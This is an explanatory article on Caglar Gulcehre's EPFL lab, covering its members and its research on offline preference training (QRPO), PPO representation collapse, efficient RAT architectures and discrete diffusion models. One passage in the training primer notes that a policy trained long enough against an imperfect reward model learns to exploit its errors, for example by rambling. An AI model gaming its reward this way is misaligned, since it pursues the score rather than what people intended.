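# Caglar Gulcehre's research agenda at the EPFL CLAIRE lab

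## The lab, its members and its stated aims

Caglar Gulcehre is a machine learning researcher who led the Caglar Gulcehre Lab for AI Research (CLAIRE) at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The lab studies large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its papers cover training models on feedback about their answers, making them more efficient to run, improving their reasoning, and aligning them, which means getting them to behave as people intend. Gulcehre came to EPFL from Google DeepMind in 2023 and left in 2026 for Microsoft AI in England. Doctoral students are first or joint first authors of much of the work, and many papers also have co-authors from other groups.

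### Career

Gulcehre first worked in Turkey, as a developer at the university METU and as a researcher at Tubitak, the state research council. According to his student page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, he began a doctorate at the University of Montreal in 2012 under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Between 2014 and 2016 he held short research posts at DeepMind, IBM, Maluuba and Microsoft. He wrote on an earlier version of his personal page that he moved to DeepMind full-time in 2017 and defended his thesis in 2018. The thesis, "Learning and time", deals with language understanding, particularly memory and curricula, meaning the order of a network's training examples.

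At DeepMind he led or co-led projects on new network architectures, on alignment and safety, and on learning from previously recorded data. Two results from 2023 are directly relevant to what the EPFL lab did next. The linear recurrent unit is a building block for networks that process text or other sequences step by step. ReST is a method for training a language model on its own higher-scoring answers.

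The ETH Board, which appoints the professors of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, made Gulcehre a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and communication systems at its meeting of 8 and 9 March 2023. According to the ETH Board's *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023), published on 10 March, the appointment allowed the School of Computer and Communication Sciences to "close a key gap in the area of machine learning". EPFL (2023) gave the same reason in its own announcement. Gulcehre's 2024 personal page also describes him as a research consultant at Google DeepMind, his former employer. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him as a scholar in its programme on reinforcement learning and control (ELLIS, *Caglar Gulcehre*).

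Gulcehre stayed at EPFL for a little over three years. The ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (22 May 2026) announced that he would leave at the end of July. He was by then on sabbatical and working as Senior Principal Research Scientist at Microsoft's AI research lab in England, where he planned to stay. The board added that he "remains interested in continued cooperation" with EPFL.

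### Aims in the lab's own words

The fullest statement of purpose is on the 2024 page, where Gulcehre describes building agents (programs that choose actions) that learn from feedback that is "often weak, sparse, and noisy in the real world" and also use unlabelled data. Feedback is weak when it gives little information about what made an answer good or bad. It is sparse when it comes rarely, as in a game where the player learns only at the end whether it has won, and noisy when two people would judge the same answer differently.

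That sentence predates the lab and appears word for word on the earlier page, which still describes Gulcehre as a DeepMind scientist. The biography on that page mentions reinforcement learning, deep learning, representation learning and natural language understanding. By 2024 the biography also mentions safety and alignment, and the list of research areas includes "Reasoning, Alignment and Safety".

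The 2024 page briefly describes the lab as working on "efficient, trustworthy, reliable" algorithms with "system-2 level reasoning abilities". The term "System 2" comes from psychology, where it means slow, deliberate thinking, such as doing long division, as opposed to the fast, intuitive judgement of System 1. The nearest equivalent for a language model is working through intermediate steps before answering. The page does not define "trustworthy" or propose a way to measure it, so readers have to consult the individual papers to see what the lab tested under that heading. Gulcehre also says that he is particularly interested in scientific applications and that neuroscience, biology and cognitive science often inspire his algorithms.

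Both versions of the personal page list lectures and workshops alongside the research, but neither takes a position on AI risk or governance.

Gulcehre's teaching was closely related to the lab's research. An older version of his EPFL staff-directory page describes a doctoral course, "Training Large Language Models", on how datasets, pre-training and post-training each affect a model's performance and how well it scales.

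### The doctoral students

Nine doctoral students appear in EPFL's records under Gulcehre's supervision, and they divide fairly cleanly by subject.

Skander Moalla works on learning from feedback. Moalla and Simon Matrenok share first authorship of the paper on quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a method that trains a model on scores for single answers. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), an earlier paper with Moalla as joint first author, examines how PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can break down when a network's internal features lose their variety. Moalla also contributed to Apertus, a much larger project to build open language models for many languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the project in a paper whose many authors include Gulcehre.

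Xiuying Wei and Justin Deschenaux both look for ways to generate text with less computation. Wei is first author of RAT, an architecture between recurrence and attention (both explained below). Mila's alumni page for Gulcehre includes the paper's abstract. Deschenaux works on discrete diffusion language models, which fill in or correct many tokens at once over several rounds, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time. ML Anthology's index page for Deschenaux lists three papers on the subject with Gulcehre, all at ICLR 2026. One has Mingyu Jo as first author, and another is a sequel to *The Diffusion Duality*, a 2025 paper that Deschenaux wrote with Subham Sekhar Sahoo and others but without Gulcehre. The diffusion work therefore comes partly from the lab and partly from a wider collaboration.

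Anja Surina leads EvoTune, in which a language model searches for better algorithms while learning from the search. Amin Mansouri is a co-author. EPFL also has a group on AI for mathematics, whose roster, *Members*, includes Gulcehre, Surina and Moalla alongside the mathematicians Emmanuel Abbe and Maryna Viazovska.

The remaining students' work is closer to the study of trained models. Tim Davidson led a study of whether language models can recognise their own answers. Mikhail Terekhov co-authored work, with Viacheslav Surkov as first author, that uses sparse autoencoders to split an image-generating model's internal activity into separate features. Liangze Jiang studies generalisation, or how a model copes with data unlike its training data. EPFL also lists Yitao Xu as one of Gulcehre's students.

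Several of them also belong to another group. EPFL lists Moalla in the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory as well as in CLAIRE, Surina also in the Chair of Mathematical Data Science, and Jiang also in the laboratory of Idiap, a research institute in Martigny. A second post usually comes with a second supervisor, though EPFL names none in these entries. Only Terekhov's directory entry explicitly shows joint supervision, with Gulcehre listed as codirector of the thesis.

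EPFL's pages list different members for the lab, mostly because they date from different times. In December 2025 the lab's own page, *The CLAIRE team*, listed seven doctoral assistants, including Jiang and Terekhov but not Davidson or Xu. The 2026 version of EPFL's directory page, *Caglar Gulcehre*, lists Terekhov as a past student who finished in 2026 and omits Jiang without explanation. It still lists seven current students (Davidson, Deschenaux, Mansouri, Moalla, Surina, Wei and Xu), but Gulcehre's own entry no longer carries the CLAIRE affiliation. Neither page makes clear what will happen to the lab's unfinished projects.

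### How a language model learns

Readers of the lab's papers need some familiarity with how developers build a language model. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

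Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. The model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way, but it is trained only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

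The computation and memory this takes depend on how the model uses earlier text. Most current language models are transformers, which rely on attention. The network compares each new token with every earlier one and takes information from those that seem most relevant. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about fifty million, a hundred times as many. The model also has to keep data on all the earlier tokens in memory while it writes.

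Recurrence avoids that growth. A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But a fixed-size summary cannot hold everything. If the network drops a name from page 1, it cannot recover it on page 50, whereas a network with attention can. Designs that combine the two are meant to keep most of the efficiency without losing too much recall.

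Post-training makes a pre-trained model useful. It includes instruction tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning and several related methods, according to the outline of Nathan Lambert's course in *Lecture 5*. In instruction tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well.

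Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible action, here each possible answer. They call an answer's score the reward. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by running code against tests. Poems and advice have no such test, and asking a person to judge every answer would take far too long. Developers therefore train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of human judgement. They often train it on preference pairs, in which someone has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt.

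A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find them. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to ramble. The usual protection is to keep the policy near a reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training. A KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) puts a price on moving away from it. Training then aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

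average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β is a number the developer chooses to set the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, KL(π, π₀) is the sum of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as those probabilities diverge.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, a policy that matches the reference model scores 0.5. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31. The best policy answers A about 73% of the time and scores 0.62. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that the best policy answers A almost every time. So β reflects how far the developer trusts the reward, and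 a poorly chosen β makes the policy either underuse good feedback or exploit bad feedback.

Another choice is where the answers come from. In online training, the current policy writes new answers as it learns, and the reward model scores them. The feedback therefore applies to the model's current behavior, but generating text throughout training is slow and takes a lot of compute. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. This takes less compute and is easier to repeat, but as the policy changes, those answers may become less like the ones it would write.

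Gulcehre worked on a version of this problem at DeepMind, in games. An offline method typically estimates the value of each action, meaning the reward it will eventually lead to. For actions that the recorded data hardly cover, some estimates are too high. The method then computes further estimates from these, so the error spreads and can ruin training. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo, Ziyu Wang and colleagues proposed a more cautious method. During training, it estimates only the value of the behaviour that produced the data, with an extra term that favours recorded actions that led to success. It looks for better actions only once, when the agent is deployed. The method outperformed other offline methods of its kind on recorded Atari games and on a difficult task in DeepMind Lab, a 3D test environment.

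## Learning from feedback: derivations and training experiments

In 2023 Gulcehre and colleagues at DeepMind introduced ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), a method for training a language model on its own best answers. The language model writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on those above a threshold before writing the next batch. Because developers can reuse each batch, this takes less compute than generating answers throughout training. According to its abstract, as reproduced in *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark on forecasting research, ReST substantially improved machine translation by both automatic metrics and human ratings. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied the idea to mathematics and code, and *ReST-RL* (2025) combined the filtering step with online reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, though, ReST discards much of the feedback,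 because an answer just above the threshold counts as much as the best one and the model learns nothing from answers below it.

### Why a single score is hard to train on

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) uses every score, high or low. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) derived it in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* from the standard objective, the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. For a given prompt, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximises this objective:

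π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and π₀ is the reference model. The partition function Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example with answers A and B and β = 1, Z is about 1.86, which gives answer A its 73% probability.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

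β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) = R(y) − β log Z

If developers knew Z, training would be ordinary regression. They could take any scored answer, from any source, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the model until the left-hand side matched. But a language model can write too many texts to list, so nobody can compute the sum directly. Estimating Z from a sample also works poorly, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, high-scoring answers. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, an answer three standard deviations above the average weighs about ten trillion times as much as an average one. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would need around e¹⁰⁰ sampled answers per prompt, a number with 44 digits.

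Direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method called REBEL avoid the problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same Z, so it disappears when one equation is subtracted from the other:

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β [log(π\*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π\*(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

REBEL directly fits the difference in rewards between two answers. DPO needs only a label for the better answer, and assumes that the probability of preferring answer y₁ rises with the difference in rewards along an S-shaped curve.

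The comparison doesn't record how good the two answers are overall. Even if both are better than nearly anything the model would write, training may make the worse one less likely. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, and the lost probability can move to texts that are not in the training data and that nobody has scored.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) learn from single scores, but both are online methods, which makes them compute-intensive. QRPO was meant to learn from single scores offline, using less compute.

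### How quantiles fix the partition function

Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers, so the distribution of their rewards is enough to calculate it exactly. QRPO replaces the raw reward with a quantile reward q(y), the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than y.

If scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is true by definition: 30% of its answers lie at or below its 30th percentile, and 80% at or below its 80th. The shape of the original scores makes no difference. The partition function becomes a simple integral with the same value for every prompt:

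Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Training then minimises a squared error, averaged over prompts and answers:

loss = average of [q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]²

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77. The target probability of an answer at quantile 0.9 is exp(9)/2,203, or about 3.7, times its probability under the reference model. The factor is about 0.07 at quantile 0.5 and 10 at the top. It is 1 at quantile 0.77, so the loss raises the probability of only the top 23% of the reference model's answers and lowers the probability of the rest. A policy that met these targets exactly would draw about 63% of its answers from the reference model's top tenth.

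Matrenok and colleagues saw this pattern in training. In one dataset, the preferred answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, training made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, where the break-even point is at least 0.95, both became less likely.

Developers have to estimate the quantiles. Before training, they generate some answers to each prompt with the reference model, score them, and find what fraction score no higher than the training answer. With ten reference answers, the typical error for an answer at quantile 0.9 is about 0.09, which changes its target probability by a factor of roughly 2.6 at β = 0.1. A direct estimate of Z would still be far noisier.

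### Results on chat and code

The chat experiments compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for answer length and drops the reference model. They started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. The training data came from two collections of prompts and answers, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models, and the best settings were chosen on separate validation data.

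The chat columns below show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The last column shows results on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
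|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

QRPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in every chat column, though it ties with DPO and SimPO on Mistral with UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, DPO and SimPO both beat it by about three points on Mistral with Magpie-Air. On LeetCode, QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, and their spreads nearly overlap. The evidence that QRPO is better is therefore fairly good on Llama but weak on Mistral.

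The best chat results also came from a setting, β = 0.0003, that Matrenok and colleagues advise against for general use. It puts the break-even quantile above 0.99, so the loss makes nearly all typical answers less likely, and the model improves only because it generalises from the differences between them. The team reports that such runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply. For models that must handle many kinds of task, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of training.

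Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias, a tendency to favour long answers whether or not they are better. They compared the length of each trained Llama model's answers with the length of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, and checked whether longer answers had gained more probability in training. Longer answers had gained more with DPO and SimPO, although SimPO's answers were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that its scores keep this correction while better-or-worse labels lose it.

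That explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO. The QRPO model in this comparison used one reference answer per prompt, so its estimated quantile could only be 0 or 1, and in effect it too learned from a better-or-worse label. Using a single reference answer also makes it harder to attribute QRPO's Magpie-Air results to the finer detail in single scores. On UltraFeedback, where QRPO used three reference answers, the Llama model's win rate is 65.6% before the length correction and 49.8% after it. This large drop suggests that long answers helped raise the uncorrected win rate.

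### What quantiles leave out

A quantile records an answer's rank but not the size of its lead. If the best answer is slightly better than the runner-up for one prompt and vastly better for another, QRPO sets the same target in both cases. The QRPO paper acknowledges that this may not suit every task. It proposes applying a further function f to the quantile, which leaves Z computable as the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. For example, f can give the rewards a bell-curve shape. But f is the same for every prompt, so it cannot restore the original gaps between particular answers. The paper also proves that for small β, a broad class of such functions leads to essentially the same optimal policy once β is rescaled to match.

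Rewards with only a few possible values need a separate derivation. Suppose a program either passes or fails, and the reference model's programs pass 20% of the time. A failing program then has quantile 0.8 and a passing one has quantile 1. At β = 0.1, the standard formula would multiply the probability of passing programs by 10 and that of failing programs by about 1.35, so the probabilities would add up to more than three, which is impossible. The correct Z for this prompt gives factors of about 3.2 and 0.44. Matrenok and colleagues provide the formula for such cases and recommend it when there are fewer than ten possible rewards, but it requires an estimate of how often each reward occurs for each prompt. Their experiments did not focus on this case, although pass-or-fail rewards are common in training for mathematics and code.

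Quantiles also become less informative as the model improves. Once nearly all its answers beat the reference model's, their quantiles cluster near 1. The paper suggests replacing the reference model with the improved one and starting another round. It shows that N rounds at a given β lead to the same policy as one round at β/N. But the proof assumes a fixed reward, and quantiles change whenever the reference model does.

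The paper leaves open how QRPO compares with online methods such as GRPO, and how well QRPO would work with online data. Other researchers have kept the original rewards and approximated Z instead. *DISA* (2026) estimates Z for each prompt before online training and then holds it fixed. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a simpler approach that replaces the log Z term with the average reward. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, this substitution would move the break-even point from 0.77 to 0.5.

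### QRPO in Apertus

QRPO's largest application so far is Apertus, the open language model project led by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used QRPO to align both first-generation models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. In their trials, QRPO and DPO performed similarly on the smaller model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. This is useful evidence at a larger scale than the original paper tested, but it is not independent, because Gulcehre advised the project, Moalla was in its core team and Matrenok contributed to it.

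The Apertus team divided β by the length of each answer, which improved results for both QRPO and DPO. They used ten reference answers per prompt. An existing reward model scored answers on ordinary topics. For politically or morally controversial topics, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven principles, including human control over AI and respect for privacy. A language model rated answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, then compared the five best in pairs. QRPO can use such rankings directly because it uses only an answer's rank among the reference answers.

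In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) align both second-generation models with DPO instead of QRPO, then briefly train the smaller one on written feedback about the charter. They also make a rough comparison with the earlier QRPO model. Starting from the first-generation 8-billion-parameter model before alignment, their best DPO run raised the average over 16 benchmarks from 47.8% to 53.4%, while the released QRPO version scores 51.0%. The gap is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because the two used different preference data and Xu and colleagues picked the best of many DPO runs on these same benchmarks. The QRPO model still scores higher on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 68.4% to 64.1%.

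Xu and colleagues also found that DPO can work much better with online data than with offline data. One version of the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on IFEval before DPO. Online DPO raised the score to 86.1%, while offline DPO left it almost unchanged at 80.0%. If QRPO also benefits from online data, its purely offline tests may understate what it can do.

### Representation collapse in PPO

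*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) studies a problem with online training, using agents that play video games and control simulated bodies. The agents learn with PPO, an algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then trains on it several times. To prevent drastic changes, PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one. Once a good action has become, say, 20% more likely, PPO stops using that example to increase its probability further. This clipping is meant to keep the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

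The team tracked the activity in the policy network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes action probabilities. They measured the variety of this activity by feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of its variation. Rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight combinations of task and network type on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. Training more times on each batch brought the collapse on sooner.

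After a collapse, most neurons in the feature layer are inactive and the policy gives the same action probabilities in every situation. The network also becomes worse at learning new targets, so further training does not reverse the collapse.

Clipping fails to prevent this because it only limits how far an example can change the policy in its own situation. Training on other situations can still change the policy there. These side effects are small when features are varied, but when features collapse, the network represents different situations similarly, so an update for one changes the policy in all of them.

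Suppose only one feature is left, with value 1 in situation X and 0.5 in situation Y. A good action starts at a probability of 50% in both, and clipping should stop it at 60%. The action reaches 60% in X first, when it is at about 55% in Y. Training on Y continues until the action reaches 60% there too, which raises its probability in X to 69%. Moalla and colleagues prove that this kind of overshoot occurs in a similar two-situation model. In their game experiments, the largest breaches of the limit came around the time of collapse. They claim a causal link only for that stage, since low rank earlier in training can be harmless.

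Their remedy, proximal feature optimization (PFO), extends the idea of a trust region to the features. It penalizes the squared difference between the network's current pre-activation features and those of the policy that collected the batch. In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO kept more neurons active, raised feature rank and reduced breaches of the clipping limit. Performance no longer collapsed in either game. These results came without tuning the strength of the penalty, which makes them more convincing.

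Other remedies were less consistent. Letting the policy share layers with PPO's critic, a network that predicts future rewards, helped in games with frequent rewards but made the collapse worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Adjusting the optimiser, which updates the network's parameters, improved the features but did not reliably prevent collapse.

All these networks were small, and none was a transformer or had normalisation layers, which keep internal activity within a stable range. The results are therefore a reason to monitor features when training language models with PPO, but they do not show that the same collapse happens in those models.

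## Efficient models and algorithm search: controlled training comparisons

The lab usually tests a new design by training one model with it and one without it, using the same text, the same settings and about the same number of parameters. The design is therefore the most likely cause of any difference in quality or efficiency.

*Griffin* (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was a forerunner of this work at DeepMind, with Gulcehre as last author. The paper describes a model that mixes recurrent layers with layers that attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Griffin matched Meta's Llama 2 on standard benchmarks, but the two models had different training data, so the team also trained a transformer on Griffin's data. At 3 billion parameters each, Griffin averaged 60.7% and the transformer 59.0%.

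Training everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the models in such comparisons are small. Most of those below have around 1 billion parameters or fewer, and the main ones were trained on about 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Llama 2 had in 2023. Two designs that perform equally well at this size may not do so at a hundred times the size, and researchers can't tell from a comparison at one size which would do better. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the gap grows or shrinks, but applying that trend to the largest commercial models is still a guess.

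The usual measure of quality is perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

### RAT: recurrence within chunks, attention between them

For every token, an attention layer computes a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, the information it passes on. A standard transformer stores a key and a value for each token. Wei, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, cut the text into chunks of L tokens and use recurrence to merge the values within each chunk into a running summary:

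new summary = g × old summary + (1 − g) × current value

The network computes the gate g, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token, separately for each number in the summary. A gate near 1 keeps the existing number, and a gate near 0 overwrites it. The keys go through the same process. At the end of a chunk, the network stores the final summary and starts a new one. Each token attends to the final summaries of all earlier chunks and to the running summary of its own chunk.

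In a standard transformer, the eleventh token of a text attends to 11 items, counting itself. In RAT with chunks of four tokens, it attends to three: the summaries of the first two chunks and the running summary of tokens 9 to 11. At token 4,096, chunks of 16 reduce the number of items from 4,096 to 256, and chunks of 64 reduce it to 64. Over a text of 4,096 tokens, chunks of 16 cut the total number of comparisons from about 8.4 million to about 526,000. With chunks of one token (L = 1), RAT becomes ordinary attention, and with one chunk for the whole text it becomes pure recurrence.

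Longer chunks require less computation but lose more detail. If the gate stayed at 0.9, the first token of a chunk would make up about 2% of the summary after 16 tokens and about 0.01% after 64. Learned gates can retain more, but perplexity still rose with chunk length. Among models with 200 million parameters trained on books, it was 13.26 with attention, 13.42 with chunks of 64 tokens, 13.72 with chunks of 256 and 14.31 with pure recurrence. When the team lengthened the training texts from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, pure recurrence became much worse while RAT and attention held steady.

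The main experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens. RAT's gates add parameters, so the team used fewer elsewhere in each layer to match the size of an ordinary attention layer. They also tested hybrids in which every other layer uses local attention, limited to the last 1,024 tokens. Throughput in the table is the highest number of tokens per second that one GPU could generate, given a prompt of 3,072 tokens. The last three columns are benchmark scores; higher is better.

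| Model | Throughput | Perplexity | Common-sense questions | Questions on a long document | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3,052 | 7.61 | 56.9 | 18.2 | 23.9 |
| RAT, chunks of 16 | 31,170 | 7.67 | 56.7 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Attention + local attention | 4,605 | 7.61 | 57.1 | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| RAT + local attention | 13,582 | 7.57 | 58.0 | 18.8 | 28.2 |

RAT generates text about ten times as fast as the standard transformer, partly because it stores a sixteenth as many keys and values, which lets the GPU process more texts at once. In training, RAT was slightly slower than attention at 4,096 tokens, but its layers were about twice as fast at 16,000 tokens and seven times as fast at 100,000. The tenfold gain in generation also held for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the team timed these models without training them, so the test doesn't measure their quality.

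At 1.3 billion parameters, RAT performs nearly as well as attention on perplexity and common-sense questions, but nearly all of those questions are under 300 tokens long, so they hardly test memory for distant text. RAT does worse on code completion and on the hardest of eight retrieval tests, which requires finding one long random identifier among many similar ones and copying it exactly. On that retrieval test, attention succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for RAT with chunks of 16 and 1.0% for RAT with chunks of 64. This fits RAT's mechanism, because blending neighbouring tokens into a summary makes it hard to preserve an exact string.

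RAT's lead on long documents is less certain. These models had no instruction tuning and often struggled with the benchmark's prompts, so Wei and colleagues advise looking only at broad trends. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions about stories. Given only a plot summary, attention scored 61.3 and RAT 60.8. When the input also included the start of the story, most of it irrelevant, attention fell to 33.0 and RAT to 43.5. The team suspects that irrelevant text interferes more with attention, but the result comes from one dataset and they did not test the explanation directly.

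The hybrid is the strongest model overall. The third model in the table is a fair comparison because it has the same local layers but ordinary attention in the others. The hybrid beats it on all three benchmarks, so local attention alone cannot explain the hybrid's lead. But the hybrid's throughput is a little over four times that of the standard transformer, instead of ten times.

### RAT+: choosing the chunk length after training

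A RAT model works well only near the chunk length it was trained with, so a developer who wants a different balance of speed and quality has to train another model. *RAT+* (Wei and Gulcehre, 2026) removes this restriction. Its recurrence runs through the whole text without restarting, and the model can attend to the running summary at every token. A developer can later save memory and time by keeping only every D-th summary, for example every 16th or 64th.

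This works only if each summary covers the tokens that the developer drops. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the recurrence to learn this, because full attention already supplies every token. Wei and Gulcehre therefore train on each batch of text in two ways, once with all the summaries available and once with only every 64th. A short adaptation on 1 billion tokens then prepares the trained model for the chosen D.

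With 1.5 billion parameters, RAT+ has a perplexity of 7.40 when it keeps every summary, 7.52 with every 16th and 7.66 with every 64th. After the same adaptation, an ordinary transformer's perplexity rises from 7.44 to 88 and 129, which is too high to be useful. The double training takes extra computation, so Wei and Gulcehre also gave a transformer a similar amount of extra training. Its perplexity with full attention was 7.41, almost the same as RAT+'s 7.40. The new design therefore helps mostly when tokens are dropped.

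RAT+ is also the lab's best evidence that an efficiency gain can persist in larger models. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures prediction error. The gap in loss between keeping every summary and keeping every 64th shrank from 0.035 in the smallest model to 0.029 at 2.6 billion parameters and 0.022 at 7.6 billion. In the largest model, keeping every 64th summary lowered the common-sense average from 64.4% to 63.1% and raised maximum throughput more than fortyfold on texts of about 16,000 tokens.

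The same model still got worse at exact retrieval, with its score falling from 99.8% to 79.1% on tests with several similar items to tell apart. Keeping every 16th summary plus full detail for the last 256 tokens gave 93.9%, with an eighth of the usual memory for keys and values. The trend is based on only three model sizes, and the largest is still small by current standards.

### Cheaper feedforward layers

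Like attention layers, the feedforward layers between them take substantial compute in a transformer. They process each token separately and hold over 60% of the parameters in the models that Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) studied in *Building on Efficient Foundations*. One of the paper's methods replaces each large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 2,048 by 8,192 has 16.8 million entries, while two tables of 2,048 by 512 and 512 by 8,192 have 5.2 million in total. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this change cut training from 352 hours to 260 but raised perplexity from 12.46 to 13.55. Thin tables are also harder to train, so the team tried starting with the full table and gradually switching to the thin ones. This reduced the perplexity gap to about 0.4 but used as much training compute as the original model, so only running the model took less compute.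 Across four sizes, the thin-table models improved faster with added compute than standard transformers did. If that trend continued, they would eventually perform better, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

### Discrete diffusion: writing many tokens at once

RAT reduces the computation needed for each new token but still generates one token at a time. Deschenaux's discrete diffusion models generate many at once. In the most common version, training replaces random tokens with a blank symbol, and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and fills in some at each step. It chooses each token without knowing the others chosen in that step, so if it fills in too many at once, they may not fit together. It might mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles", for example. Good text can therefore take a thousand steps,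 which cancels the gain in speed.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2024) reduce the number of steps with self-distillation through time. A copy of the model learns to predict in one step what the original predicts over two. The copy then serves as the original for the next round, so each round halves the number of steps. After seven rounds, GPT-2, an older language model, gave a higher probability to the final model's text at 32 steps than to the first model's at 1,024. Repetitive text can also get a high probability, so the team checked diversity, which fell only slightly.

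The headline speed of eight times that of an ordinary language model is for 16 steps. At 32 steps, the speed was about four times as high. Deschenaux and Gulcehre measured both speeds on untrained models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is reasonable for timing, and tested quality on models with up to 860 million parameters.

Once a blank-filling model has chosen a token, it normally cannot change it. In *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II*, Deschenaux, Gulcehre and Sahoo (2026) study uniform-state diffusion, in which training replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, so the model learns to correct any token at any time. Their new sampler, the procedure that produces text from the model's predictions, adds a little randomness at each step, giving the model more chances to fix earlier mistakes. With it, text quality keeps improving as the number of steps grows, whereas the standard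 sampler levels off. They also cut training time by 25% and peak memory by 33% with little change in perplexity. The resulting model's perplexity on a collection of web text was 25.2, compared with 23.2 for a blank-filling model and 17.5 for an ordinary transformer.

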